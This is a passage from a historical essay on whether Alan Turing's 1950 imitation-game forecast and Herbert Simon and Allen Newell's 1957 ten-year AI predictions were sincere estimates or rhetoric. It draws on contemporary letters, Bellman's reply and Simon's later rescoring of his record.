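Turing was also inconsistent about what the machine was allowed to do. In a lecture in Manchester in about 1951, he said that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) concludes that a valid player can't be specially prepared for the game, which would rule out ELIZA. But in the 1952 discussion, Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human. The first rule makes the task much harder than the second, so we still partly have to guess how hard a task he was predicting a machine would manage.

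A private letter helps in judging how confident Turing was. In about June 1951, a few weeks after the talk, he wrote to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley about the differences between brains and computing machines, in a letter that Gonçalves prints in part. Turing thought the difference was largely one of quantity, but that a machine would probably need far more storage than anyone had, "and possibly more than we shall ever have". He also thought people might have the storage but fail to "find an appropriate programme".

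Turing had no audience to impress in the letter, and he allowed for complete failure. That fits someone who had just called success "probable" better than someone who was 95% sure of it by 2000. His doubt is also easier to understand because he was discussing how to calculate a brain's behaviour from its neurons, which could take much more storage than five minutes of conversation. He gives no date, so we can't use the letter to confirm the year. But he wasn't hiding his doubts from the public, because he had also told radio listeners that nobody knew how to write the program.

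Turing may also have given a longer date in 1952 because he had become more cautious. Archibald Clow, a BBC producer who met him in 1950, reported that he didn't seem keen to talk along the lines of his article in *Mind*, and suspected that a bad reception had made him "excessively cautious". If so, Turing may have privately hoped that a machine could enter a real contest with a human being sooner than the "at least 100 years" he gave. He was still willing to defend thinking machines, however. His mother Sara's biography, *Alan M. Turing* (2012), relates that in the 1952 discussion with Jefferson he "vigorously maintained" that machines could be said to think, and took most of the criticism for it.

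### Gandy and the word "propaganda"

The best-known evidence that Turing had other purposes comes from Robin Gandy, his friend and only doctoral student, who later took over the editing of his papers. In a 1996 essay, Gandy recalled that Turing had intended the 1950 article "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". Turing wanted to persuade philosophers, mathematicians and scientists that it was time to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. He wrote the article quickly, and Gandy remembered him reading passages aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle".

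Gandy was in the room, and few people knew Turing better. He published his recollection 46 years after the article, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. It is weak evidence about the date, though, because Gandy doesn't identify the funny passages. The passage in which a machine discusses whether Mr Pickwick would mind being compared to a winter's day is a more likely candidate than a sentence about storage capacity and percentages.

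The propaganda also promoted the claim that computers could behave intelligently, and nothing in Gandy's account suggests that Turing doubted this claim. People often make propaganda for things they believe. For example, a doctor who writes a propaganda poster telling smokers they will lose ten years of life may be quite sure of that figure.

Even so, Gandy's story is slight evidence that Turing picked the date for effect. Suppose someone starts out thinking that Turing was equally likely to have believed the date or to have picked it for effect. To use two invented numbers, suppose also that the chance he would have written and read out the article as Gandy describes is 90% if he picked the date for effect and 70% if he believed it, since he was a playful writer anyway. Gandy's testimony then raises the probability that he picked it for effect from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

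A propagandist might also adjust a figure he broadly believes to suit his case. If Turing thought anything from forty to eighty years was plausible, he had a reason to publish fifty. The date would then be a little more optimistic than his actual expectations, but still worth scoring as a prediction.

At least one early reader took Turing at his word. Christopher Holme, the BBC executive who overruled Clow and put Turing on the air, wrote that "Basically Turing does no more than declare his faith" in what was practically achievable in the immediate future. Holme made the machines sound more imminent than Turing had, but he evidently read the article as a sincere statement about what engineers could do.

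### Hartree, Jefferson and Polanyi

Gandy didn't name the people Turing wanted to persuade. Gonçalves identifies three of them, all Fellows of the Royal Society with more prestigious posts than Turing's, and reads the 1950 article as a reply to them.

Hartree wrote to *The Times* in November 1946 to object to the phrase "electronic brain". In a 1949 book, he supported his objection with Ada Lovelace's remark, made a century earlier, that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered by proposing a machine that learns from experience, and about a quarter of his 1950 article concerns learning machines. Hartree called it "a stimulating and exciting question" whether anyone could build equipment that would think for itself, and denied only that existing or planned machines could do so.

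In a lecture in London in June 1949, Jefferson refused to accept that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". When *The Times* asked Turing for a reply, he said he saw no reason why machines shouldn't enter every field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He added that a sonnet by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. The *British Medical Journal* guessed that he "did not mean this to be taken too seriously". Yet in the 1950 article Turing imagined an interrogator questioning a machine about its sonnet. His copy of Jefferson's lecture survives, with pencil marks beside the demand for a sonnet and a passage on Descartes, who had proposed conversation as a way to tell people from machines.

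The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opened a seminar on minds and machines at Manchester in October 1949. He argued that people can solve problems that machines can't, based on Gödel's theorems, which show that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Turing answered an objection of this kind in the article. Gonçalves thinks that Polanyi also talked him out of using chess as his main example, by pointing out that people can fully specify its rules. This claim is less certain than the pencil marks, because Gonçalves takes the point about chess from a book that Polanyi published nine years after the seminar.

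Gonçalves's boldest suggestion is that Turing built the game partly as a joke at Jefferson's expense. Jefferson had said that sex hormones shape behaviour in ways that no automaton could copy, and that a real tortoise would soon find a mechanical one "a disappointing mate". Turing's article opens with a game in which a man pretends to be a woman. The human player sits beside the impostor for comparison, as the real tortoise does in Jefferson's example.

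This debate explains much of the article, including the sonnet, the learning machines and perhaps the choice of conversation, but it doesn't explain why Turing chose fifty years. Hartree, Jefferson and Polanyi argued about what machines could do in principle, or what existing ones could do, and none of their arguments depended on a date. A prediction of five hundred years would have answered "never" just as well. When Turing replied to Jefferson in *The Times*, at the height of the argument, he said only that it might take years to settle down to the new possibilities.

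A date fifty years away was also a weak provocation, because it put little pressure on anyone to change his mind quickly. By 2000, Hartree would have been 103, Polanyi 109 and Jefferson 114. But the distance makes the date a slightly weaker sign of conviction. Turing would have been 88, so he risked much less embarrassment than someone who promised a computer chess champion within ten years.

### A thought experiment with a date

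In his 2024 article, Gonçalves goes further and argues that people who try to run the imitation game have taken Turing too literally. He finds four versions of the game in the text: a man against a woman, a machine against a woman, a machine against a man, and one machine against another. The physicist Ernst Mach had described varying the conditions in this way as the basic method of thought experiments. In Mach's example, a stone falls from greater and greater distances until it is as far away as the Moon, and the reader sees that the Moon must be falling too. On this reading, Turing varied the players to loosen the idea that only people can think, and he left out details such as how many interrogators to use because he wasn't designing a practical experiment.

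Gonçalves also makes a good case that Turing used irony against his critics. In June 1949, the editors of the *British Medical Journal* and a priest writing to *The Times* both cited *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel about the threat of machines taking over, as a warning. Turing cited Butler too, in 1950 and 1951, as a picture of what might be coming. But he could have been teasing his critics about their fears and still have meant his dates.

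Gonçalves's argument bears on the date mainly because he treats the 70% forecast about conversation as a rhetorical way of putting Turing's other forecast, about how people would come to talk of machines. The 1951 talk is hard to reconcile with this reading, because Turing repeated the forecast about conversation there without predicting how people would use words. He seems to have held the forecast about conversation as a separate belief.

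Gonçalves writes that if the research went as Turing proposed, Turing did expect machines to be so advanced by 2000 that people would commonly talk of them as thinking. This forecast is conditional, which moves Turing towards the programmatic reading. It also replaces the resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether the event has happened, because a scorer would have to look at how people talk instead of how often interrogators are right. Either way, Turing would have been sincere about the date.

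Copeland, James Moor and Daniel Dennett all treat the game as a real experiment. In his introduction to Turing's article, Copeland argues that Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking that works in the real world, not as a definition. He reads the opening game between a man and a woman as part of the scoring, because it provides a baseline for the experiment. Copeland also answers the well-known objection that a machine could pass without thinking by looking up its replies in a huge table of ready-made conversations. He replies that no such machine could work in a reasonable time, and that Turing needed his test to succeed only in the actual world.

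Dennett's experience suggests that the two sides are closer than they seem. In 1984 he called the test "plenty strong enough" and challenged anyone to improve on it. He later spent three years chairing the committee of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. By 1997 he was complaining that the test "requires too much Disney and not enough science". In his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), he wrote about the trouble that follows when "a thought experiment becomes a real experiment". Newton imagined a cannonball fired fast enough to circle the Earth, and engineers eventually put satellites into orbit. Newton could have guessed a date for the first satellite without spoiling his thought experiment, and readers could have judged him on that guess.

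*The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* defends the test and takes the experiment seriously, but dismisses the date Turing gave in 1950 as a "throwaway remark" that was merely his personal prediction. The literal reading requires only that the date was his personal prediction. It also wasn't a throwaway remark, because Turing gave the same date on the radio seven months later.

Turing died in June 1954 without ever having to explain a missed deadline, so the evidence for what he meant comes mostly from his own statements from 1946 to 1952. Gandy's memories can't replace an explanation from Turing himself. In May 1953, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy gave him a chance to return to the subject by inviting him to contribute to *Automata Studies*, a collection they were editing. He declined because he had spent two years on the mathematics of biological growth, but said he expected to get back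 to cybernetics "very shortly". The book's preface, published in 1956, stated that Turing had speculated that computers could satisfy his test "within a few decades". He had said it would take at least a hundred years if no questions were barred.

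## The 1957 speech, its audience and Bellman's challenge

Unlike Turing, Simon and Newell were soon challenged on their dates. On 20 March 1958, four months after Simon's speech, the journal *Operations Research* received a letter from the mathematician Richard Bellman mocking the four predictions. The deadline was still more than nine years away, so they could easily have said that they had been speaking loosely. How much their answer reveals depends partly on what Simon was trying to do in his Pittsburgh speech.

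### An after-dinner speech

Simon spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America's twelfth national meeting, held in Pittsburgh, his home city. Operations researchers use mathematics to plan things like production, stock and transport, and many of them had trained in the natural sciences or engineering. Simon had trained in political science, and he teased them about the difference with "a true story" in which the economist Adam Smith was the real inventor of the digital computer.

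Conversable Economist's *How Adam Smith's Idea of the Division of Labor Led to the Digital Computer* (2019) reprints the story. A French government committee had asked Gaspard de Prony for an enormous set of mathematical tables, including the logarithms of every number from 1 to 200,000. Prony realised that even with three or four experienced helpers he wouldn't live to finish. He found Smith's book in a bookshop, opened it at the chapter on making pins, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. He set up two workshops that did the same calculations and checked each other. Charles Babbage later saw that a machine could do the clerical work. Simon said the story gave "underdogs like myself" something to point to when the achievements of the natural sciences became too embarrassing.

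The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein report in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that when they discussed the anecdote with Simon decades later, he still thought it excellent and added, "I hope it is true". So Simon was capable of telling a banquet audience that a story was true when he mostly just liked it. But he had told the diners that the story came from Babbage, and any physicist in the room would have noticed the teasing. He introduced the predictions much more soberly, with his short list of working programs.

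Simon joked again straight after the predictions, saying he had no wish to shock anyone, if that was even possible "in an age of nuclear fission and prospective interplanetary travel". The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, six weeks earlier, so his audience had less reason than a modern reader to take a ten-year forecast as a joke.

### What Simon wanted from operations research

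In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport, who was writing about the Turing test, emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Simon replied that the reasons for the four predictions had nothing to do with that test, and suggested reading the whole article, which is about the kind of problem that operations researchers could not yet solve.

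Simon called a problem well-structured if people can state it explicitly in numbers and then solve it with a known and practical method of calculation. Deciding how much of each product a factory should make, given its prices and machine hours, can be such a problem. In the extracts that Conversable Economist reprints, he describes several ways a problem can be ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has to find words rather than numbers. Someone judging a school system has no agreed measure of success. For most practical problems, he said, nobody has a workable algorithm, meaning a procedure that is sure to produce the answer.

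He then told his hosts that most of an executive's important decisions were closer to the ill-structured end. He said operations research had helped factory managers and production-scheduling clerks more than vice-presidents and boards. He wanted the field to take up heuristics, the rules of thumb that he and Newell had built into their programs.

Chess shows how much searching heuristics can save. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves in each position, and a computer looks three moves ahead for both sides. It must examine 30 to the sixth power, or 729 million, lines of play. At a hypothetical thousand lines a second, that takes more than eight days for a single move. If a rule of thumb picks the three most promising moves in each position, only 3 to the sixth power, or 729, lines remain, and the computer needs less than a second. The saving is useful only if the rule seldom discards the best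 move, so a chess champion built this way would have been a spectacular demonstration of heuristics.

The other predictions supported the same argument. Music has no numerical measure of success, so Simon had to refer to critics' judgment. A mathematician looking for an important theorem has no procedure that is sure to find one in a reasonable time. And if psychologists wrote their theories as programs, they would be describing the heuristics that executives use when they rely on judgment.

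Simon's argument therefore gave him a motive to choose early dates. An operations researcher who expected heuristic programs to become powerful in fifty years could reasonably ignore them, but ten years was soon enough to affect what he studied next. The historian of economics Philip Mirowski writes in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* (2003) that by the mid-1950s operations researchers risked becoming a specialised service on a level with accountants. Newell and Simon argued that the profession could reach chief executives and generals only by learning to handle intuition and strategy. Cliff Shaw, who wrote the theorem program with them, also remembered seeing AI as a way to go beyond the limits of operations research.

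Any motive Simon had to exaggerate to his audience was also a reason to be careful, because he could expect to meet many of them again in 1967, when his predictions came due. He was 41 and was addressing a professional society in his own city.

The speech's closing summary contains a better clue to Simon's confidence. He said it was time "to bring my speculations to a close", according to the text reprinted in *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), a post on the blog Acquisition Talk. People can speculate with less confidence than they need to predict, so he may have been less sure than his numbered list suggests. But he was describing the whole talk, including his account of operations researchers' daily work, and he had called only the four dated items predictions. Speakers also often use words like "speculations" out of politeness.

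In the same summary, Simon said that "the way is open to deal scientifically with ill-structured problems". A programmatic speaker would say this, and Simon plainly did want to recruit people to a research programme. Few joined, and in 1987 he recalled, in a passage Mirowski quotes, that AI and operations research "went their separate ways" after about 1960. This would have given him a good excuse later if he had made his dates depend on people joining, but he attached no such condition.

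### A forecast about psychologists

Simon's prediction about psychology depended unusually heavily on other people's choices, because most theories in psychology could become programs only if most psychologists agreed to write them that way. A team of programmers could win the chess title even if chess players opposed the idea. Simon could also help make the psychology prediction true by persuading enough psychologists of it. The programmatic and provocative readings are therefore more plausible for psychology than for chess.

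Behaviourists dominated American psychology at the time. They explained what people do by stimuli and rewards, and distrusted talk of inner processes. Simon, by contrast, expected most theories in psychology to describe inner processes step by step, as a programmer would. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out that he and Newell also changed the vocabulary of research. An "experiment" could now mean running a simulation, and the "subject" could be a program instead of a large group of undergraduates. Newell and Simon named their theorem program, the Logic Theorist, as a co-author of a paper they sent to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected the paper.

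Psychologists criticised the speech heavily, but provoking them was probably not Simon's main aim. He made the prediction to operations researchers at the banquet and then published it in their journal, when he could have addressed psychologists directly.

Simon did address psychologists in 1958, in a much milder tone. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, published in the *Psychological Review*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote that a theory should predict how well a problem solver does on a given task, and explain which processes the solver uses and what mechanisms carry them out. They offered "some evidence" for their own theory, drawn from "currently accepted facts", and stressed how much it had in common with earlier psychology.

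Simon told operations researchers that psychology was about to change completely, but told psychologists that he was building on their work. He could easily have been adjusting the message to suit each audience. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked him about this in the 1990s, Simon insisted that the emphasis on continuity was "not a ploy, but a genuine attempt" to end the rivalry between schools of psychology. He said he had carefully assessed earlier work, including Karl Duncker's, which had asked people to think aloud while solving problems. He compared his theory to relativity, which kept the older physics as a good approximation at ordinary speeds. Gigerenzer and Goldstein weren't persuaded, because they could find no precedent in psychology for describing thought as a computer process.

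Simon was defending the emphasis on continuity, not the ten-year date, so his remark can't show that he believed the date. It does help answer the suspicion that he was contradicting himself, because the prediction was about the form that theories would take. A psychologist could keep Duncker's findings and express them as a program.

Simon also acted on the forecast at Carnegie. From about 1961, he, Newell and a colleague had government money for computer simulation in the psychology department. They tried to persuade its younger members to join them, arguing that the new psychology was "the wave of the future". Most of them, Simon recalled, "did not become believers". He was still trying to recruit people, so this isn't the same as a private statement of belief. But he was now advising junior colleagues about their careers, and he would have to keep working with them if he was wrong. He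 therefore probably believed in the direction of the change, though he might have said the same if he had expected it to take thirty years.

Even sympathetic psychologists found the machines hard to use. George Miller, who co-founded Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, had co-written a book so close to Newell and Simon's ideas that the two men accused him and his co-authors of stealing them. In 1965 and 1966, the center's computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, but debugging and maintenance took up 56 of those hours. In 1969, two years after Simon's deadline, the center was still running experiments on the computer but no simulations of thought.

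### Bellman's letter and the reply

Bellman was well placed to judge the speech. He had introduced dynamic programming, a method for solving problems that involve a long series of decisions by breaking them into stages, and he worked at the RAND Corporation, as did Newell. He may also have been somewhat irritated, since Simon had just told operations researchers that their existing mathematical tools could handle only well-structured problems.

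In *Letter to the Editor*, Bellman (1958) offered a fundamental "Principle of Optimism" for anyone who wants to be a prophet "with honor" in his own time and country: "Never make negative predictions." He was joking about the Gospel saying that a prophet has no honour in his own country, as Simon and Newell had joked about Genesis.

The joke has a serious point about incentives. Someone who says that a computer will never be chess champion could be proved wrong at any time, while someone who says that it will happen gets credit for vision immediately and can't be proved wrong until the time runs out. On this view, people make optimistic predictions to get credit, whether or not they believe them, which is close to the provocative reading. This has a weakness as an account of Simon's motives, though, because someone who only wanted the credit would do better to give no date, or one after his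 retirement, and Simon would be 51 at his deadline.

Bellman also read the dates literally. In the part of his letter that Acquisition Talk quotes, he described them as predictions of what computers would do "within ten years". He was less careful about their content, and took Simon to be predicting that most of psychology would depend on computers. That is a much easier test than Simon's actual prediction. Harvard's center could have passed it in 1969 by using its computer to run experiments.

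Simon and Newell's answer appeared in the same issue. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), they wrote that Bellman thought their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and said they would comment on each point in turn. "Incorrect" is the important word for the dates because it fits a forecast better than a goal. If they had meant the ten years as a goal, they could most simply have answered that Bellman had mistaken a plan for a forecast. Instead, their opening sentence refers to "our predictions", the word Simon had used at the banquet.

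Accusing Simon and Newell of sensationalism amounts to saying that they meant their predictions to provoke. Their denial is weak evidence about their motives, because hardly anyone would admit to sensationalism in a professional journal.

Bellman's complaint about irresponsibility drew the clearest answer. He was objecting to a claim about the present, Simon's statement to the banquet that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Bellman thought it irresponsible to use such words of machines "without a careful statement" of what they meant and, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, believed Simon was spreading mysticism.

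Bellman had given Simon and Newell the chance to define "think" as something narrower than what people do. The printed speech had some precedents for this. When Simon described the theorem program, he put "creative" and "intuitive" in inverted commas, as writers do with words they don't quite mean. But he and Newell replied that they had given no special explanation because they meant by the words "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

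This reply rules out a figurative reading of the claim about thinking, at least as Simon and Newell presented it in 1958. It also fits their research, since they were using the theorem program to predict how people solve problems. If a person and a program find a proof by the same steps, it is natural to say that both are thinking. Nearly forty years later, Simon was still telling Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he didn't consider the idea of the mind as a computer to be merely a metaphor.

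Meaning the words literally is different from being confident about the deadlines, however. A psychologist could believe that the Logic Theorist really thinks and still expect it to take a century for a computer to become chess champion. An engineer could believe that machines don't think but will soon be fast enough to win. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, took nearly this view in 1997, when he said that the project was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way" and that the computer played "through sheer speed of calculation".

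The claim that machines already thought gave Simon some reason to expect quick progress. If a program already solved logic problems the way people do, then chess might need only more heuristics of the same kind, and a few years of work could be enough. The reply to Bellman therefore makes it somewhat more likely that the two men believed their ten-year prediction. But the truth of their sentence about the words does not depend on whether a computer took ten years or forty to win at chess.

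Mirowski thinks Newell and Simon were deliberately ambiguous about their aims. They sometimes presented the goal as a machine that could replace people in an army or a firm, and sometimes as a set of programs to help people do their jobs. Mirowski believes they blurred the two to get a new discipline started. Minsky joked in a 1974 interview that Newell and Simon had "always pretended" to be interested in how humans work, while his own group had pretended not to care.

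If Mirowski is right, their public statements are a less reliable guide to what they were trying to build. But people can be vague about a technology's purpose and still have a definite view of what it will soon be able to do. For example, a computer could become chess champion in 1967 whether its makers hoped to replace generals or advise them.

### Newell's share

Newell put his name to both the speech and the reply. The reply is better evidence of his own view, because by then he knew that a distinguished colleague at RAND found the predictions absurd, and he could have left Simon to defend the "I am willing" of the banquet speech alone.

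Simon and Newell attached a biblical footnote to the speech to explain who had done what, but it is less informative. It refers to the story in Genesis in which Jacob covers his hands with goatskin so that his blind father, Isaac, will take him for his hairy brother Esau. Isaac notices that the voice is Jacob's but the hands feel like Esau's, and he gives Jacob the blessing anyway. Simon gave the speech in Pittsburgh, so he was the voice and Newell was presumably the hands.

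In his memoir of Newell in the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Simon recalls that they found common ground quickly when they met in 1952, partly because both were fascinated by heuristics. A later article on problem solving by Simon and Newell describes Newell as "in full partnership from the very beginning". Simon is therefore unlikely to have announced four ten-year predictions in both their names without Newell's agreement. But they may not have been equally confident. If Simon gave the chess prediction an 80% chance and Newell gave it 55%, both could honestly have agreed to the prediction.

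Newell's later doubts concerned psychology. In a 1973 paper, "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win", he wrote that half of him believed all was well with the field, while the other half was distressed and confused. Psychologists kept framing questions as pairs of opposites, such as nature versus nurture or conscious versus unconscious, and he thought the issues only grew "muddier and muddier". Simon disagreed and wrote that the game could be won.

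According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, this was Newell and Simon's only public disagreement in 35 years of working together. If so, Newell never publicly disowned the ten-year dates, although he was willing to contradict Simon in print about the state of psychology. His 1973 complaint was about how psychologists did research, and he could have made it even if he had fully expected them to be writing programs by 1967.

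## How Simon defended and rescored his predictions

Simon lived for 33 years after his deadline, and people kept asking him about it. He usually answered cheerfully. By 1994 he was claiming three of the four predictions had come true on time, and in 1998 he said he would make them all again.

### Simon's statements from 1974 to 1998

Pamela McCorduck, Simon's friend and neighbour in Pittsburgh, interviewed him in 1974 for *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. In *Herbert Simon*, a chapter of her later memoir *This Could Be Important*, she recalls that he explained the missed predictions for her history, "not entirely convincingly". She doesn't repeat his explanation, but her doubt is more credible because she admired him. When she asks herself what drove him to make such claims, she points to his competitiveness rather than to any plan for winning people over. A competitive man may well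 overrate his chances, so her account is consistent with Simon having meant his predictions literally.

Simon's autobiography, *Models of My Life* (1991), describes the research in detail. The chapter on 1956 to 1978, a period that includes both the speech and the deadline, does not mention the four predictions. Simon does describe what he had been doing just before he made them.

In October 1955, Simon and Newell agreed to try to program a machine to solve geometry problems by Christmas. Both "felt strongly that we had an excellent chance to succeed". They soon switched to logic, which needs no diagrams, and on 15 December Simon worked through a first proof by hand, following the rules as a computer would. The computer produced its first complete proof in August 1956. The next spring, recordings of people thinking aloud showed that the program's methods weren't much like theirs. By the end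 of October 1957, Simon and Newell had outlined a better program, the General Problem Solver, which compares the present situation with the goal and looks for a way to reduce the difference. Simon gave the banquet speech about two weeks later.

After two years like that, Simon could easily have believed that ten more would be enough. His account of autumn 1955 is also more reliable than most memories, because he took it from a memorandum he had written in July 1957.

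The Christmas deadline is a good example of a sincere programmatic date. Simon and Newell agreed to do the work themselves and thought they would probably manage it. At the banquet, by contrast, Simon didn't say who would write the champion chess program. He also recalls in the autobiography that "no detailed master plan" guided the group's research. They worked on several problems at once and put their effort wherever they made progress. A group that worked this way is unlikely to have meant the four ten-year predictions as a schedule.

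The sociologist Sherry Turkle reviewed Simon's autobiography for *The New York Times* in March 1991. In *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas*, Turkle (1991) complained that he barely acknowledged four decades of controversy about AI. But she thought he believed his large claims and predictions. She wrote that he did not make them "in a spirit of hyperbole", although his simplifications had helped him to start and protect a new discipline.

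In a short telephone interview printed beside the review, Simon told Sarah Boxer that he was still happy with his prediction and that "only the time frame was a bit short". He was talking about chess, and more than 33 years had passed since the speech, so "a bit" was probably a joke. Still, he was admitting that he had got the time wrong, which makes most sense if he had meant the ten years as an estimate. He still stood by the claim that a computer would win the title one day, but without the ten-year limit, that would have been a much safer prediction in 1957.

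Simon gave his fullest defence in June 1994 to Doug Stewart of the science magazine *Omni*. In Stewart's *Herbert A. Simon: Thinking Machines* (1994), Simon dismissed the idea that AI had a disappointing record as a myth. When Stewart asked about all the rosy predictions that AI researchers had made, Simon replied, "Starting with mine," and went through the four predictions, saying which had come true. He chose to bring up his own predictions and score them, when he could have told Stewart that they were never meant to be scored.

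Simon's last known comment on the predictions is in a 1998 email to William Rapaport, who had asked only for a reference. Simon wrote that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again in an equivalent position, "and for the same reasons". He added in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn."

"Futurology" suggests forecasting, but "successful" could mean that the predictions were accurate or that they had a good effect. "Reasons" is also ambiguous, since it could mean reasons for believing the predictions or for publishing them. Simon referred Rapaport to the whole article for his reasons, and the article contains both kinds. He based the predictions on recent programs and the speed of research, and he was also trying to interest operations researchers in heuristics. The email therefore does little to show whether he meant the dates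 literally or rhetorically, except that he showed no sign of wanting to retract them.

### Three successes out of four

Simon was 77 when he talked to Stewart, and he restated the predictions from memory. His versions differ from the ones he gave at the banquet:

| In 1957 | In 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | "music of aesthetic interest" | Easier, and no critics |
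| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem" | Easier, without "discover" or "new" |
| Most theories in psychology are programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | Most are programs | Harder |
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | A computer is world chess champion | Slightly harder |

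Two of the changes made Simon's predictions easier to meet and two made them harder, so he was probably misremembering rather than cheating. But he counted the two easier predictions as successes, and in both cases the change affected the score.

Stewart suggested that the verdict on music was subjective, and Simon disagreed. He said he had played records of two computer compositions, the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing. They told him they found the music "aesthetically interesting". Simon pointed out that he had never said it had to be great music, and concluded that it had passed his test.

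Hiding the composer was a good idea, because musicians who knew that a computer had written the piece might have marked it down out of prejudice or up out of surprise. But the standard Simon then applied was too low. He was right that he hadn't promised great music, but "considerable aesthetic value" is a good deal more than interest, since listeners can find a piece interesting without enjoying it.

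A few musicians in a room with Simon are also a weak substitute for critics, who publish their opinions and have less reason to be polite. Suppose a polite musician would call four in five unfamiliar pieces interesting, whatever their merit. Three such musicians would then all call a piece interesting about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Simon doesn't mention playing them any human music for comparison, so we can't tell from their answers whether they thought the computer's work was better than an average student's.

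The 1994 standard has a worse problem, because a computer had already met it when Simon made the prediction. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) includes extracts in which Simon's competent judge had already found the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting", the same words Simon later reported from his musicians. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had finished the *Illiac Suite* before the speech, so Simon was partly testing his prediction on music that already existed when he made it. He must have meant something more demanding in 1957, since he allowed ten years for it to happen.

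The *Computer Cantata* is a fairer test because it dates from the 1960s. If critics had widely praised it, Simon would have a good case under his original wording. But he cites no critics, so the music prediction remains unproven on the evidence he gave Stewart.

Simon didn't name the theorem he was counting. The Logic Theorist's best proof is an obvious candidate, since he was proud of it and it delighted the philosopher Bertrand Russell, but it came too early to fulfil a prediction about the following ten years. Simon described it to Russell in a letter of September 1957, two months before the speech. The proof replaced a much more complicated one in *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's work on the foundations of mathematics. The theorem itself was old. According to Simon's autobiography, the logician Stephen Kleene rejected the paper about the proof because it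 contained no new result.

A better candidate is SAM's lemma, a result about lattices, which are a kind of ordered structure in algebra. In the mid-1960s, an interactive program called SAM V, for "semi-automated mathematics", derived a formula while mathematicians were working with it, and the formula helped settle an open question. The lemma was new and came before the deadline. It is less clear that the computer discovered it, because a person was guiding the work and had to recognize how the formula could be used.

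SAM's lemma falls short of Simon's prediction mainly because he had specified an "important" theorem, and few mathematicians outside lattice theory would have noticed the lemma. The four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any flat map) was certainly important. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer checking a huge number of cases, but that was nine years after Simon's deadline, and they had devised the proof themselves. If Simon had SAM's lemma in mind, he could claim a partial success in 1967, but it is hard to claim more under his own wording.

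On psychology, Simon granted Stewart that "we could quibble about the word *most*", and then argued that the General Problem Solver and a number of other programs were widely accepted. But the forecast depended on that word, because at least one theory in psychology already took the form of a program in 1957, the one he and Newell had written. The wide acceptance of some programs doesn't show that most theories had taken that form.

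Simon's other statements count against him here. In a 1979 article that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, he listed reasons the new ideas had spread slowly, including that psychologists didn't know computers well and most campuses lacked suitable machines. He also estimated that the number of researchers in the new psychology at his university had "probably doubled or tripled" between about 1973 and 1979.

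This estimate gives a rough upper limit on how many psychologists in the department were doing such work in 1973, six years after Simon's deadline. Even if all of them were doing it by 1979, which is a very generous assumption, and the department hadn't grown, no more than half were doing it in 1973 if the number had doubled since then, and only a third if it had tripled. Growth in the department could change these figures a little, but this was the centre of the movement, and other universities were surely further behind.

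The longer 1957 wording, which allowed for qualitative statements about programs, gives Simon a better defence than the one he offered Stewart. He wrote in his autobiography that by 1991 the label "information-processing" had become "positively faddish" in psychology, and that many psychologists who used it had no commitment to writing programs. If their theories count, the prediction may have come true, though late. Simon also wrote that in 1991 psychologists were still neglecting one of his group's main programs, a model of how people memorise words. Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that neither the psychology prediction nor the chess one came true in time. When they sent Simon their account of why psychologists had taken up the computer so slowly, he called it convincing.

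Simon's score of three out of four is therefore too generous. A judge who kept to the 1957 wording would probably give him a partial success for the theorem, leave the music open and fail him on psychology and chess. His scoring still shows that he regarded the predictions as claims that had turned out true or false, and that he wanted credit for the true ones.

### Chess and the missing effort

Simon was much harder on himself about chess. He told Stewart that he had been "off by a factor of four", and that a computer would take 40 years instead of ten to become champion. When Stewart asked whether he ever admitted being wrong, Simon said he did it all the time, but hadn't been wrong about these predictions. Stewart reminded him of the chess prediction, and Simon agreed.

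Simon's correction was also a new prediction. Forty years from the speech was November 1997, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov that May, so his revised date was off by about six months. This was an easier forecast, since some programs already played at grandmaster strength when he made it. The correction is still revealing because he only replaced ten with forty, as someone does after underestimating how long a job will take.

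He also had an excuse, which he called his "alibi". He said the field had seemed so exciting that he expected "a huge increase in effort on computer chess", which never came. This resembles the programmatic reading, but Simon was saying that he had expected researchers to make a large effort, not that he had said in 1957 that a computer would be champion if they did.

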